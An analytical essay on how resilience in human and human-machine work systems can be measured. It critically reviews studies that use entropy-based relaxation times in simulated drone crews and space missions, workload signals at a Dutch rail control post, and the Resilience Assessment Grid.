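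A system that has never met a disturbance may be resilient, robust and adaptive, but it has not shown any of these properties. Its plans, reserves and training can support a prediction, but they do not show what it will do. A record with no disturbances may also be wrong. Woods argues that people who adapt well make hard work look easy, so managers at a distance often miss the small failures that staff catch every day. Brtis and colleagues would credit a system with resilience if it avoided trouble by its own efforts, for example by moving its equipment out of a flood plain. Hoffman and Hancock's definition would not, because nothing pushed the system past its envelope.

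### Survival and circularity

The fourth case raises an objection that threatens the whole concept of resilience. If people call a system resilient because it survived a crisis, explaining its survival by its resilience is circular. The explanation adds nothing to the fact of survival, and no crisis could prove it wrong, because people would say that any system that failed had not been resilient.

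Woods offers a partial answer, which is that adaptive capacity exists before the events that call on it. Resilience would then be like the solubility of sugar. A dry lump of sugar is soluble, and a chemist can give reasons for thinking so without putting it in water. Survival would also be imperfect evidence of resilience, since a brittle system may survive if the crisis is mild and a resilient one may fail if it is severe enough.

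This avoids circularity only if someone measures the capacity without using the outcome. For example, an evaluator could score twenty emergency departments in the autumn on spare staff and performance in surprise drills, then see which cope best with the winter. This test is not circular because the high scorers could do no better than the rest, in which case the measure would have failed.

Much of the evidence in the field does not meet this standard. Woods writes that the key evidence comes from cases in which graceful extensibility grew to compensate for brittleness, or wore away until the system failed. Son and colleagues likewise report vigorous efforts to describe resilient patterns "in hindsight". An investigator who already knows that a team succeeded will easily find something in its behaviour to call resilient, and may overlook the same behaviour in a team that failed. Such cases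 are therefore a good source of ideas about what to measure, but weak evidence that a measure works.

### Whether there is one quantity to measure

In the *Epilogue* to *Resilience Engineering in Practice*, Hollnagel argues that resilience is something a system does, not something it has, so it cannot be measured by counting outcomes such as accidents. He proposes instead using a grid of questions to assess a system's abilities to respond, monitor, anticipate and learn. Researchers who study development and the environment have similar doubts for different reasons. Alliance Bioversity-CIAT's *Can we actually measure resilience?* calls resilience a latent variable, meaning that it cannot be observed directly, and notes that it has no universal unit. A researcher in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Assessing resilience* (2015) warns that reducing resilience to a single unit may block understanding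 of how a system works.

Even if resilience is something a system does rather than something it has, it could still be measured, just as a stopwatch measures running well enough. Hollnagel's own definition also calls resilience an "intrinsic ability", which is surely something a system has. Woods, who shares the view that resilience is a verb, writes that systems "possess varieties of adaptive capacity". It is clearer to say that a system has a capacity and sometimes exercises it. Hollnagel is still right that accident counts are a poor measure, since a low count may reflect a year with few disturbances.

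The worry about treating resilience as a single quantity is more serious. Intelligence is also a latent variable, and psychologists summarise it in one number because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. The parts of resilience may not correlate in this way, and in the power poles example they do not.

Brtis and colleagues nevertheless suggest a metric for anyone who must choose just one: the expected availability of the required capability. The evaluator lists scenarios, estimates the probability *p* of each and the availability *A* of the capability in it, and adds up the products:

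R = p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + … + pₙAₙ

Suppose two hospitals each face normal conditions with a probability of 0.90, a power cut with 0.09 and a flood with 0.01. Both are fully available in normal conditions. In a power cut, the first keeps 95% of its services and the second keeps 90%. In a flood, the first keeps 20% and the second 65%. Weighting availability by these probabilities gives both hospitals a score of 0.9875, although a flood would nearly close the first and leave the second mostly working. Events that nobody listed have no assigned probability, so the score leaves them out. In Hoffman and Hancock's terms, it measures robustness to foreseen events.

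Hoffman and Hancock argue that resilience can be measured. They write that sceptics "must be met with quantitative answers", and they propose an approach for comparing resilience across systems and fields. Such a comparison does not need a universal unit, but the evaluator has to answer the questions that the Stockholm researchers put first: resilience of what, to what, for whom and for what purpose. Two emergency departments that face the same unannounced surge, with the same patients at stake, can be compared on how long they take to reorganise and how much care they provide meanwhile. Their scores would not show which would cope better with a cyberattack, and there is no obvious way to place either department on a common scale with an airliner's crew.

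## Timing the response to a disruption

A work system takes time to change when events push it past its competence envelope. An evaluator can therefore quantify resilience by timing the change, provided that someone can identify when it began and when it was complete. Hoffman and Hancock proposed this in *Measuring Resilience*, based on analysis rather than an experiment, and left its validation to later research. The fullest attempt to apply it is a pair of experiments with simulated drone crews.

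### Recognising, devising and carrying out a change

As Grimm and colleagues summarise the proposal, a disrupted system must recognise that it needs to change, devise the change and carry it out. A more resilient system needs less time for these steps.

Suppose casualties from a train crash reach two emergency departments at 9 p.m., and both departments end up using a hotel as a ward.

| Step | First department | Second department |
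|---|---|---|
| Recognising that the surge plan is not enough | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Devising the hotel ward | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Moving the first patients in | 50 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |

The two departments would appear equal if only their overall response times were measured. The separate times suggest that the first should work on transport and the second on noticing trouble sooner.

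Recognition is hard to time because it happens in someone's head, so an evaluator usually has to infer it from a later remark or action. The steps can also overlap, for example if nurses start moving patients before anyone has finished the plan. Son and colleagues, who adapted the approach to emergency management, concede that thinking in a large organisation does not run neatly from one step to the next. They propose separately measuring how long the organisation takes to detect an event, decide, act and recover. They would also record its use of resources and the steadiness of its performance, to show whether it had responded quickly at the expense of either. They had not yet validated the scheme and planned to do so in training exercises, because they considered real emergencies too hard to observe and control.

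In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* (2019), Demir, McNeese and colleagues measured how long a crew in a drone simulation took to design a new process and how long it took to implement it. They calculated both times from when crew members sent text messages and expressed each as a share of a 2,400-second mission, so 120 seconds spent designing a process would count as 0.05.

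Crews coped better when their displays failed than when the supposedly autonomous pilot misbehaved. Demir and colleagues suggest that a blank display is obvious, that a pilot's odd behaviour takes longer to identify, and that people may have trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little. The time limit for each failure also depended on its difficulty, so the comparison does not isolate any of these causes.

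### The simulated drone crews

Grimm and colleagues' first experiment had the same number of teams (22), number of missions (ten) and types of failure as Demir's study. The two papers almost certainly analyse the same teams, so their results do not independently confirm each other.

Each crew had three members, who communicated by text chat. The navigator planned the route and sent the pilot the height and speed limits for each target. The pilot flew the aircraft, and the photographer set the camera and took the pictures. A mission lasted 40 minutes and had 11 to 20 targets.

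Two of the three crew members were volunteers. The researchers told them that the pilot was an autonomous agent, but it was a trained experimenter working from a script in another room. This setup, called a Wizard of Oz design, let the researchers make the "machine" fail in the same way for every crew. The script copied the limited language of an earlier software pilot, so the volunteers received cheat sheets on how to phrase their messages. The results therefore concern a machine partner that communicated more rigidly than current AI agents do.

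The first experiment began with training and a mission without failures. Each later mission included two failures, which lasted five to seven minutes each, and the last mission also ended with a ten-minute cyberattack. Grimm and colleagues left the attack out of their statistical analysis of this experiment because it happened only once. The second experiment had 30 new teams, five missions and a wider range of failures.

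| Failure | What went wrong | What the crew had to do | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | The pilot's or photographer's screen lost flight or target data | Get the data from other crew members | Both |
| Autonomy | The pilot misunderstood messages or left a target too early | Notice, then repeat the information or send the pilot back | Both |
| Cyberattack | A hijacked pilot gave false information and flew towards an enemy waypoint | Report the deviation to an intelligence officer | Both |
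| Hybrid | The pilot lost flight data and also left the target early | Combine both kinds of response | Second |
| Power-down | The screens went dark one after another | Pass on information before it disappeared | Second |
| Communication cut | The photographer's messages no longer reached the pilot | Relay them through the navigator | Second |

The second experiment also compared three kinds of training, with ten teams in each group. The control group received standard training. In the "coordination coaching" group, the trainers explained what information each member needed, and the pilot prompted people who were slow to send it. In the "trust calibration" group, the trainers described the pilot as imperfect and still under development, made it respond late during practice, and encouraged people to persist. The researchers expected coaching to help with automation failures and trust calibration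 to help with autonomy failures.

### From sensor readings to relaxation times

Grimm and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no judge to decide when a crew has recognised a problem. They used a four-step method to look for the moment when the pattern of activity changed.

1. **Code the state of the system every second.** The software recorded 39 signals: 9 for communication, 9 for the vehicle and 21 for the controls. A chat channel was either in use or not, and speed could be rising, falling, constant or in an alarm state. Each distinct combination of signals counted as one state of the whole system. The researchers also coded the communication, vehicle and control "layers" separately.
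2. **Measure the variety of states in a 120-second window.** They used Shannon entropy, a standard measure from information theory.
3. **Slide the window forward one second at a time.** This produces a continuous series of entropy values, which Grimm and colleagues read as the amount of reorganisation under way.
4. **Time the extreme values after a failure begins.** These times are the relaxation times.

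The formula for entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where *p* is the share of the window that the system spends in a given state, and the sum runs over all the states that occur. If the system stays in one state for all 120 seconds, *p* is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the entropy is 0 bits. If the system spends 30 seconds in each of four states, every term is ¼ × log₂ ¼ = −½. The four terms add up to −2, so the entropy is 2 bits. A split of 90 seconds and 30 seconds between two states gives about 0.81 bits. The maximum, with a different state every second, is log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits.

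Entropy does not depend on the order of the states. If four states occur in equal shares, a crew following a practised routine scores 2 bits, and so does a crew floundering among the states at random. High entropy is therefore evidence of varied activity, which may or may not be useful.

The window also introduces a delay. If a crew works steadily in one state and switches permanently to another the instant a failure begins, a window covering the previous two minutes will contain equal amounts of both states after 60 seconds. Entropy will peak then, at 1 bit, and return to 0 after 120 seconds. Because the peak comes a minute after the crew changed, peak time should not be interpreted as a reaction time, though the delay matters less for comparing crews.

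Grimm and colleagues derived a second series to measure how novel the reorganisation was. For each moment, an algorithm finds earlier moments with similar entropy, follows them 20 seconds forward and averages the results to make a forecast. The novelty score is the difference between this forecast and the actual entropy. It can be large because activity became unexpectedly varied or unexpectedly uniform.

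They took three relaxation times from each series, all counted from the start of the failure:

- The initial time ends when the series first crosses a statistical threshold, and stands for starting a response.
- The peak time ends at the most extreme value, and stands for adaptation.
- The end time is the last moment at which the series is still beyond the threshold, and stands for recovery.

If the initial time is 40 seconds, the peak time 90 seconds and the end time 200 seconds, the intervals are 40, 50 and 110 seconds.

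Grimm and colleagues do not claim an exact match with Hoffman and Hancock's three steps. For example, a photographer who notices a fault after 10 seconds but thinks about it silently until second 50 has recognised the problem long before any sensor registers a change. "Recovery" here means that activity has settled down, whether or not performance has improved, so a crew that quickly gave up and returned to its routine could have a very short end time.

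### Scoring how well a crew recovered

To find out whether short relaxation times go with good work, the researchers scored performance separately in three ways. The first score covered the whole mission. Each crew began with 1,000 points and lost some for missed targets, alarms, and fuel and battery use. The second recorded whether the crew photographed the target affected by a failure. The third, target processing efficiency, ran from 0 to 1,000 and was higher when the crew spent less time within range of a target before photographing it. All three are HEAT measures, used here as the standard for judging relaxation time, which is a different kind of measure.

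Grimm and colleagues call the fourth measure the ground truth resilience score. It is efficiency on the next target minus efficiency on the failure target. Three invented teams show how it works.

| Team | Failure target | Next target | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 850 | 450 |
| B | 820 | 850 | 30 |
| C | 200 | 230 | 30 |

Team A's performance dropped sharply after the failure and then recovered. Team B was robust, since the failure hardly affected it. Team C performed poorly throughout, yet its recovery score equals B's. Team A has the highest score because it lost the most performance, so ranking teams by this score alone would put A far ahead of B.

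Grimm and colleagues recognised the problem and also classified teams by their most common pattern. Across the two experiments, 29 teams typically did well on both targets, 9 did badly and then recovered, and 19 did badly on both. No team typically did well on the failure target and badly afterwards. (The counts add up to 57 although there were only 52 teams, perhaps because some teams had two equally common patterns.) About two in five of the 48 teams whose scores typically changed little were like Team C, which did badly on both targets. An evaluator who uses the recovery score has to report the two efficiency scores next to it.

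### What the experiments found

In both experiments, activity was more varied, as measured by entropy, during failures than in routine flight. In the first experiment, entropy was higher in autonomy failures than in automation failures. In the second, autonomy failures also produced the most entropy, although the researchers had designed other failures to be more complex.

Some of this increase may come from the failures themselves. A scripted pilot who keeps asking the same question or turns away from a target changes the recorded states even if the volunteers do nothing. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the increase was also about the same for low-, medium- and high-performing teams. The amount of reorganisation did not distinguish good teams from poor ones, so timing was the more promising measure.

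The researchers predicted that crews with shorter relaxation times would perform better, which would appear as a negative correlation between relaxation time and performance score. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The table gives the main results, with a range where the three relaxation times gave different values.

| Experiment and failure | Relaxation times from | Compared with | Correlation |
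|---|---|---|---|
| First, autonomy | Vehicle entropy | Efficiency on the failure target | −0.32 to −0.33 |
| First, autonomy | Vehicle entropy | Recovery score | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| First, automation | Controls entropy | Photographing the failure target | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| Second, automation | Vehicle entropy | Efficiency on the failure target | About −0.28 |
| Second, autonomy | Vehicle novelty | Mission score | 0.29 to 0.33 |
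| Second, hybrid | Communication novelty | Efficiency on the failure target | −0.52 |
| Second, hybrid | Communication novelty | Recovery score | 0.51 |
| Second, power-down | Whole-system entropy | Efficiency on the failure target | −0.39 to −0.40 |
| Second, cyberattack | Vehicle entropy | Mission score | −0.44 to −0.53 |
| Second, cyberattack | Communication novelty | Recovery score | 0.51 to 0.52 |

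The communication cut produced no significant correlations. For the other failures, faster crews often did better, but the layer that showed this relationship varied from failure to failure. Grimm and colleagues found no simple rule for predicting the layer. They suggest that responses to complex failures may be "bespoke", which is plausible, but chance would also produce a scattered pattern.

The strongest result of the first experiment was not replicated in the second. In the first, crews whose vehicle entropy settled sooner in an autonomy failure (a shorter relaxation time) were more efficient, with correlations of up to −0.33. In the second, the only significant correlations for autonomy failures were between longer relaxation times and better mission scores. Grimm and colleagues point out that the mission score covers 40 minutes of flying and not just the failure, which may explain the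 reversal.

### Many tests and few clear predictions

The first experiment had two kinds of failure, two series, four performance scores, four layers (counting the whole system as one) and three relaxation times, which together give 192 correlations. If no real relationships existed, about ten of these would be significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Grimm and colleagues list 32, but the tests overlap so much that the comparison is only rough.

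The signs of these correlations give more reason for doubt. The researchers predicted negative correlations for the three ordinary performance scores, which account for 25 of the 32 correlations, but 12 of those 25 are negative and 13 are positive.

Because they ran many tests, Grimm and colleagues focused on correlations stronger than 0.3 in either direction. Only three in the first experiment were that strong, all between vehicle entropy and efficiency in autonomy failures. The team did not use the strict Bonferroni correction, which would have required a p-value below 0.00026, because it makes real effects easy to miss. The three results would probably have passed it anyway, since the analysis covered roughly 140 failures or more.

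Those failures came from only 22 teams, though. A team that is generally quick and efficient contributes several similar points, which an ordinary correlation treats as independent. Efficiency and vehicle entropy may also partly reflect the same event. When the pilot reaches the right height and speed sooner, the vehicle's signals change sooner and the photographer can finish sooner. A correlation of −0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in efficiency, so it would be a weak basis for judging an individual crew.

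The second experiment had six kinds of failure, so the same combinations would make 576 correlations. About 29 would be significant by chance alone, and Grimm and colleagues list 41. Many are larger than those in the first experiment, partly because the samples were smaller. With 30 teams, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant, so only large ones can make the list.

For the recovery score, the researchers accepted either a negative or a positive correlation. They would interpret a negative correlation as resilience in the sense of recovery, because fast crews recovered the most, and a positive one as robustness, because fast crews had little to recover from. Both interpretations make sense, but they mean the prediction can fail only if there is no correlation.

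The positive correlations between relaxation time and the recovery score also add less information than they seem to. The score is calculated by subtracting efficiency on the failure target, so anything associated with high efficiency there will tend to be associated with a low score. In the first experiment's autonomy failures, the correlation between that efficiency and the recovery score was −0.63, and relaxation time's correlation with that efficiency was −0.33. If relaxation time were related to the recovery score only through that efficiency, the expected correlation would be −0.33 × −0.63, or about 0.21. The observed correlations for the peak and end times in the vehicle layer were both 0.20. Those for the initial time and the whole-system times were somewhat higher, at 0.25 to 0.30, so these times may have a small additional relationship with the recovery score.

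### Thresholds that every failure crosses

Grimm and colleagues calculated each failure's threshold for an "extreme" value from the data recorded during that failure, so that every failure would yield all three relaxation times (initial, peak and end). As a result, even a robust crew that had no need to change would get all three. Suppose one crew's entropy wavers between 3.0 and 3.2 bits throughout a failure, and another's jumps from 3 bits to 6. Both crews get all three times, although the first has hardly reorganised.

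A threshold taken from routine flight would avoid this, and the first mission could have supplied one because it had no failures. Some crews would then never cross the threshold, and the evaluator would have to record "no reorganisation detected" instead of a time. This is less convenient for calculating correlations but more informative.

The existing threshold also limits live use. Grimm and colleagues hope that trainers and operators will one day follow a crew's resilience in real time. Entropy can be updated every second, but nobody can calculate this threshold, or be sure that the peak has passed, until the failure is over.

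In most rows of the correlation table, the three relaxation times have almost the same correlation. In the hybrid failures, for example, their correlations with efficiency were −0.522, −0.522 and −0.524. This suggests that the three times usually rose and fell together, as expected, because all are counted from the start of the failure and a late start delays everything after it. The experiments therefore give little evidence that the three phases can be measured separately. Correlating the intervals between the times would be a better test, because it could distinguish a crew that was slow to start but quick to finish.

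The comparison of training groups has a different flaw. Grimm and colleagues predicted that training would make a group more resilient "in the form of stronger resilience correlations". But the strength of a correlation shows how closely speed and performance are related within a group, not how fast or how good the group is. If training made all ten teams respond equally quickly, there would be no correlation to measure, and the training would appear to have failed even if it had been highly successful.

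None of the results matched the prediction. Among coached teams in automation failures, *slower* communication correlated with better mission scores (0.56 to 0.64). Trust calibration showed strong correlations in automation failures, where the researchers had not expected them, but none in autonomy failures. A direct comparison of the groups' average relaxation times would have been easier to interpret.

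Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that the very large number of correlations makes the results hard to interpret cleanly, and they recommend a simpler experiment with fewer layers and failures. It would help to choose one layer, one relaxation time and one performance score beforehand, and to analyse the results by team. The present evidence justifies that experiment but is too weak for choosing between two real crews. Another problem is that crews that face two staged failures in every mission may no longer be surprised by them.

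### The area under a recovery curve

Engineers who study resilience often plot performance against time. The curve starts at its normal level, falls when a disruption hits and then climbs back. One summary of the damage is the area between the normal level P₀ and the actual performance P(t):

Loss = ∫ (P₀ − P(t)) dt

This combines how far performance fell with how long it stayed down. Grimm and colleagues' "resilience curve" differs because it plots entropy, which usually rises in a crisis.

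Suppose two crews normally perform at 100. One falls to 20 for 5 minutes, and the other falls to 80 for 20 minutes. The first crew does better on recovery time, the second does better on the size of the drop, and they tie on the area lost under the performance curve, which is 400 point-minutes for each. Which crew is preferable depends on the job. An intensive care unit could probably tolerate slightly slower service for 20 minutes much better than an almost complete stop for 5.

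When the loss occurs can also matter. Ferris (2021), in *Measurement of resilience and the time value of resilience*, takes a measure based on the area under the performance curve and asks whether resilience has a time value, as money does in engineering economics. For example, the resilience of packaging for perishable goods is worth much less once the goods have expired. An evaluator can account for this by giving more weight to the minutes that matter most, but choosing the weights is a policy decision.

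Averaging recovery curves can be misleading. If one crew's performance drops to zero between minutes 5 and 10, and another's between minutes 15 and 20, their average curve shows two dips to half the normal level, even though each crew had a single drop to zero. The average curve still gives the correct average area, but it gives the wrong depth and recovery time for the drop.

Calculating the area requires performance scores frequent enough to draw a curve. The drone crews received an efficiency score only at each target, about once every two to four minutes, and the recovery score uses just two of these points. Entropy is available every second and does not require a definition of good performance, but without that definition it cannot show how much a failure reduced performance. The two kinds of measure could work well together, since the area gives the size of the loss and the response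 times help show where the delay arose.

### A scripted space mission

The same research group later tested its relaxation-time measures on a larger system. In *Observing resilient performance in space-based teaming mission using digital technologies*, Yin, Grimm and colleagues (2025) simulated a space mission. *An AI Manager System to Mitigate Coordination Challenges for Distributed Human-Machine Teaming*, by Cooke, Gorman and Liljenstolpe, describes the mission in more detail. Eight people played ground controllers, astronauts, a robot and the operators of orbiters and a Mars rover. During the mission, an asteroid struck the Moon colony, a spacewalker came loose from the space station and the colony's robot proved untrustworthy.

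Everyone followed a script. In the "resilient" run, they responded to each problem in good time, and in the "non-resilient" run, they delayed their response or ignored the problem for a while and carried on with their routine. The researchers calculated the entropy of radio communication over a 60-second window, half the length used for the drones. The initial, peak and end times were shorter in the resilient run.

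The eight participants were members of the research team, and Yin and colleagues accurately call the runs engineering tests. The researchers had written the delay into the script, so they knew in advance what the measurements should find. The test shows that the sensors and software can detect a slow response among eight people and several vehicles. It cannot show that real crews with shorter relaxation times cope better, because the script determined how the participants responded.

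The team also measured each communication channel's influence using average mutual information, which is how much an observer can infer about the state of the whole system from what one part is doing. The busiest channels were mostly the most influential, with some exceptions. In the non-resilient run, for example, the link from mission control to one of the astronauts ranked seventh by number of messages but fourth by influence.

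Cooke and colleagues want to build these measures into an AI system that monitors a large operation, flags unusual patterns and recommends a remedy. They found that turning the numbers into useful advice required different work in every application. Scripted runs also produce too little data for machine learning, and critical disruptions in real systems are rare.

### Related work since 2025

In *A Distributed Teaming Testbed for Human-Machine Collaboration in Futuristic Space Missions* (2025), Zahmat Doost, Yin and colleagues continued the space work with entropy, relaxation times and influence. They report that resilient teams recovered faster from disruptions. This would support the measure only if they had classed teams as resilient by something other than recovery speed. The study is also not an independent replication, because several of the researchers worked on the earlier studies.

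In *Coordination Restructuring in Team Training*, David, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026) tested entropy on teams without a machine partner. They studied nine teams of four students learning to resuscitate patients in cardiac arrest, and compared videos of each team's first practice round and its final assessment eight weeks later. They sorted everything the students said into 14 kinds of behaviour, such as giving an instruction or acknowledging a message, and noted whether the leader or another member was speaking. They then calculated entropy over a sliding window of 26 consecutive items for the first round and 21 for the final assessment.

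Teams with more frequent entropy peaks received higher ratings from their instructor. The frequency of peaks accounted for 46% of the variation in ratings before training and 49% after it. With only nine teams, these percentages are very uncertain, as David and colleagues warn. They also report that higher-rated teams spent more time in orderly phases after training, which would mean that good teams reorganise often but settle quickly. The statistics for this second finding are inconsistent. An F value of 4.17 with 1 and 7 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.08, not the reported 0.017.

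This study supports the general idea that changes in the variety of a team's behaviour are related to how well the team works. It does not test relaxation times, because its windows are defined by number of remarks instead of seconds and it does not measure time from a particular failure.

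## Signs of spare capacity in ordinary work

Evaluators can measure relaxation time only when something goes wrong, and in a well-run control room that may not happen for months. They can instead look for spare capacity, or its gradual loss, during normal work. Safety researchers call such measures leading indicators, because they should change before performance does. Evaluators still need a disruption to find out whether the indicators were accurate.

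### The stress-strain model

When engineers test a metal bar, they pull it harder and harder and record how far it stretches. The load is the stress and the stretch is the strain. In 2006 Woods and John Wreathall applied this idea to work systems. Stress became the demand that events place on a system, and strain became the way the system stretches to meet it. A graph with demand on one axis and stretch on the other has three parts:

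- In the routine region, extra demand calls for a roughly proportional extra effort, and existing plans and staff can supply it.
- In the extra region, the usual response falls behind, and people improvise to keep up.
- At the breaking point, they run out of ways to adapt and performance collapses.

Woods compares the change at the edge of a system's envelope to the brittle failure of a material under stress. In the earlier emergency department examples, the routine region would end at 18 patients an hour, and the hotel ward would belong to the extra region.

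The slope of the line in the routine region can reveal a loss of capacity before anyone reaches the limit. Suppose the signallers in a railway control room together have 120 minutes an hour to spare for late trains. If each late train takes 6 minutes, they can handle 20 an hour. New software then raises this to 8 minutes, so the limit falls to 15. The room has lost a quarter of its capacity, but on an ordinary day with five late trains an hour, the work rises only from 30 minutes an hour to 40 and punctuality stays the same. Only the steeper slope shows the loss. *Measuring Workload Weak Resilience Signals at a Rail Control Post* (Siegel and Schraagen, 2014) describes a change of slope as a creeping failure that a large load would expose.

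This reasoning depends on the line staying straight and the 120 minutes being a fixed limit. In metals, stiffness and strength are different properties. Most grades of steel stretch almost equally under a small load, but some can bear several times as much as others before they break. Two control rooms could likewise have the same slope on ordinary days but differ greatly in how well their staff improvise. Siegel and Schraagen call the extra capacity "hidden" and look to ordinary work only for clues about it.

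### Drawing the curve for a control room

To draw the curve, an evaluator needs a common unit for demand. A failed signal, a trespasser on the line and a late train place very different demands on staff, so counting events would not be enough. The evaluator also has to record demand separately from the staff's response. Time on the telephone, for example, is a poor measure of demand if busy signallers stop answering calls.

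For the other axis, Son and colleagues suggest some usable quantities in their proposal for emergency management. They would count the tasks a team completes per hour and the number it handles in parallel. They would also put a monetary value on the people, equipment and material in use, and record how much the team used, how fast and for whom. Finally, they would compare the variety of disturbances with the variety of responses. Each disturbance has requirements, and the system fails when its responses, including improvised ones, leave some unmet.

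The evaluator must then mark where each region of the curve ends. This requires recording when staff depart from the written procedure and defining collapse, for instance as the moment when signallers halt all trains because they have lost track of them. Most control rooms seldom or never collapse, so the right-hand end of the curve would be missing. An engineer can also break many identical bars, whereas a control room changes between busy days as it hires, trains and reorganises. A curve drawn from a year of records would therefore combine data from several slightly different systems.

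### Workload at a Dutch rail control post

Siegel and Schraagen tried to measure the slope in real operations. They studied 44 signallers at a Dutch control post for one working week just before a group of workstations was reorganised to make it more efficient, and for another two months later. The signallers in the reorganised group sat together, rotated positions and gained a planner. A second group, which was not reorganised, served as a reference.

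The researchers took three measurements in five-minute slots:

- Task load came from computer logs and telephone time.
- Subjective workload came from the signallers, who rated it from 1 ("not demanding") to 9 ("work too demanding") whenever a rectangle blinked on a screen.
- Heart rate variability, which tends to fall as workload rises, came from chest straps that 39% of the signallers agreed to wear.

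They calculated task load as

L = S × (monitoring + planning + manual actions + phone time)

Each term in brackets runs from 0 to 1. The researchers calculated the first three by dividing the count in a slot by the highest count in the test period. *S* runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the number of active tasks, because switching between tasks adds to the load. If the four terms are 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.3 and *S* is 1.5, the load is 0.9 out of a possible 8. The logs did not record whether anyone was watching the screens, so the researchers assumed that monitoring grew in proportion to the number of automated actions.

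A "stretch" begins when the workload rating rises above its usual level and ends after it has returned. Siegel and Schraagen divided the sum of the workload ratings over this period by the sum of the task load. A high ratio means that the work felt harder than expected from the logs. In the first week the ratio averaged 5.69, with a standard deviation of 2.57, so they set a threshold of 9, about one standard deviation above the average. A large stretch with a ratio above the threshold counted as a weak resilience signal, a possible loss of resilience that someone should look into. They compare it to mild chest pain, which may be a spasm or a heart problem that only great exertion would reveal.

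Two stretches in the second week qualified.

| | First signal | Second signal |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 195 minutes | 350 minutes |
| Average workload rating | 4.17 | 3.01 |
| Total of ratings | 163 | 211 |
| Total task load | 11.55 | 23.03 |
| Ratio | 14.11 | 9.16 |

Both occurred at the same workstation during shunting, which is moving rolling stock around. Three train companies had a lot of unplanned rolling stock, which the signallers had to deal with by hand. The researchers had therefore found a real burden by following the signals, but they found no evidence that the reorganisation had used up spare capacity.

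It is less clear that the ratio measures capacity. Average task load per slot was about 0.30 in the first signal and 0.33 in the second, compared with 0.50 for all stretches that week except the planner's. During the second signal, the signaller's average rating corresponded to "some spare time", so the ratio was high mainly because the logs recorded little work. The planner's average ratio was 11.83 for the same reason, and Siegel and Schraagen excluded the planner when comparing the groups. Shunting may also involve effort that the logs miss. The average ratio rose in both groups between the two weeks because there were fewer telephone calls, not because people felt busier.

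Two results support the method less than they seem to. Total ratings and total task load had correlations of 0.90 and 0.88 in the two weeks, but both totals grow with the length of a stretch, so a strong correlation was almost inevitable. In 83% of the stretches examined, heart rate variability was lower during the stretch than the higher of the readings at its start and end. But if the readings had fluctuated at random, the average during a stretch would still have been below the higher reading about 75% of the time.

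Neither week included any special events, so the study could not test whether the signals predict trouble. Siegel and Schraagen say they need a longer period with significant disruptions. They also describe a weak signal as a prompt for investigation rather than an alarm. This use requires less proof, because an hour spent asking why shunting is so tiring is worthwhile even if the answer has nothing to do with resilience.

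### Four responses to overload

How people respond when they have too much work is a different kind of evidence. Woods and Hollnagel identified four responses that recur in fields such as healthcare and aviation. *Responses to Overload as Foundation for a Resilient Project and Organizational Health Metric* (Bigelow, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) proposed regularly logging these responses at a software firm.

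| Response | Example in a software team | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Shed load | Drop a customer's request | Short |
| Reduce thoroughness | Produce a design before fully understanding the problem | Short |
| Recruit resources | Add people, money or equipment | Long |
| Shift work in time | Move a task to the next work period | Long |

At the company in He and colleagues' study, code reviewers wrote fewer comments, possibly because they were reviewing less thoroughly, and the automated reviewers were an extra resource. With a log of such responses, managers could have noticed the pressure on reviewing while output was still rising.

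In the pilot, project leaders answered a survey every two weeks, with questions such as whether anyone had changed a deadline or needed to reduce their workload. Bigelow and colleagues were still deciding whether the five-point scale should record the amount of each response or the change since the last survey. One leader intended to enter 3 when things were going well, while others would enter 5. People may also be reluctant to admit that they cut corners, and may fear that reporting shed work will make them look like the weakest member of the team.

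Task-tracking software records new deadlines and added staff, so it could supply some of the data without a survey. Bigelow and colleagues point out that these records do not show why a deadline moved. A team might postpone a minor task because it is overwhelmed, or because it is sensibly keeping time free for more important work. An evaluator would learn more by plotting the responses against demand. A team that sheds load in its busiest week of the year is probably coping, but one that has started shedding load in quiet weeks may have little spare capacity. The pilot produced only anecdotal evidence that teams communicated more and were more aware of their situation.

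### The Resilience Assessment Grid

The Resilience Assessment Grid, or Resilience Analysis Grid, is the set of questions that Hollnagel proposed instead of counting outcomes such as accidents. It covers four "potentials":

- Responding is knowing what to do.
- Monitoring is knowing what to look for.
- Learning is knowing what has happened.
- Anticipating is knowing what to expect.

*Resilience Analysis Grid–Rasch Rating Scale Model for Measuring Organizational Resilience Potential* (Falegnami, Tomassi and colleagues, 2025) divides the grid method into four phases. The evaluator defines the system, adapts the questions to it with the help of experts, collects ratings from people who know the system, and combines the ratings in a star-shaped chart. The chart shows the organisation at one point in time, to be compared with later charts of the same organisation. Hollnagel does not consider the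 grid suitable for comparing different organisations.

Some survey questions bear directly on spare capacity. *Assessing resilience potentials in management of occupational safety and health in hospitals* (Afonso-Fernandes, Barbosa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 404 staff at three Portuguese hospitals. One item was about whether staff had the money, equipment and people to work safely under pressure and a high workload. The hospitals averaged 2.5, 2.7 and 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and in each hospital this was the lowest score among the eight items on responding. Other items, such as the timing of staff medical examinations, have much less to do with spare capacity.

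*The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare* (Safi, Thude and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 studies. All reported that the grid helped people understand how staff manage complicated everyday work. Only one repeated the assessment, although the grid is meant for tracking change. Two reported that hospitals had carried out improvements, and none measured the benefits systematically.

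The review also found no standard way to score the answers. One questionnaire had 23 items on responding, 6 on monitoring, 5 on learning and 3 on anticipating. Its author averaged the items for each potential separately. Averaging all 37 together would have given responding 62% of the weight and anticipating 8%. Some researchers have asked experts to set the weights by comparing items in pairs. Falegnami and colleagues point out that this would take 741 comparisons (39 × 38 ÷ 2) for the 39 questions in Hollnagel's standard version.

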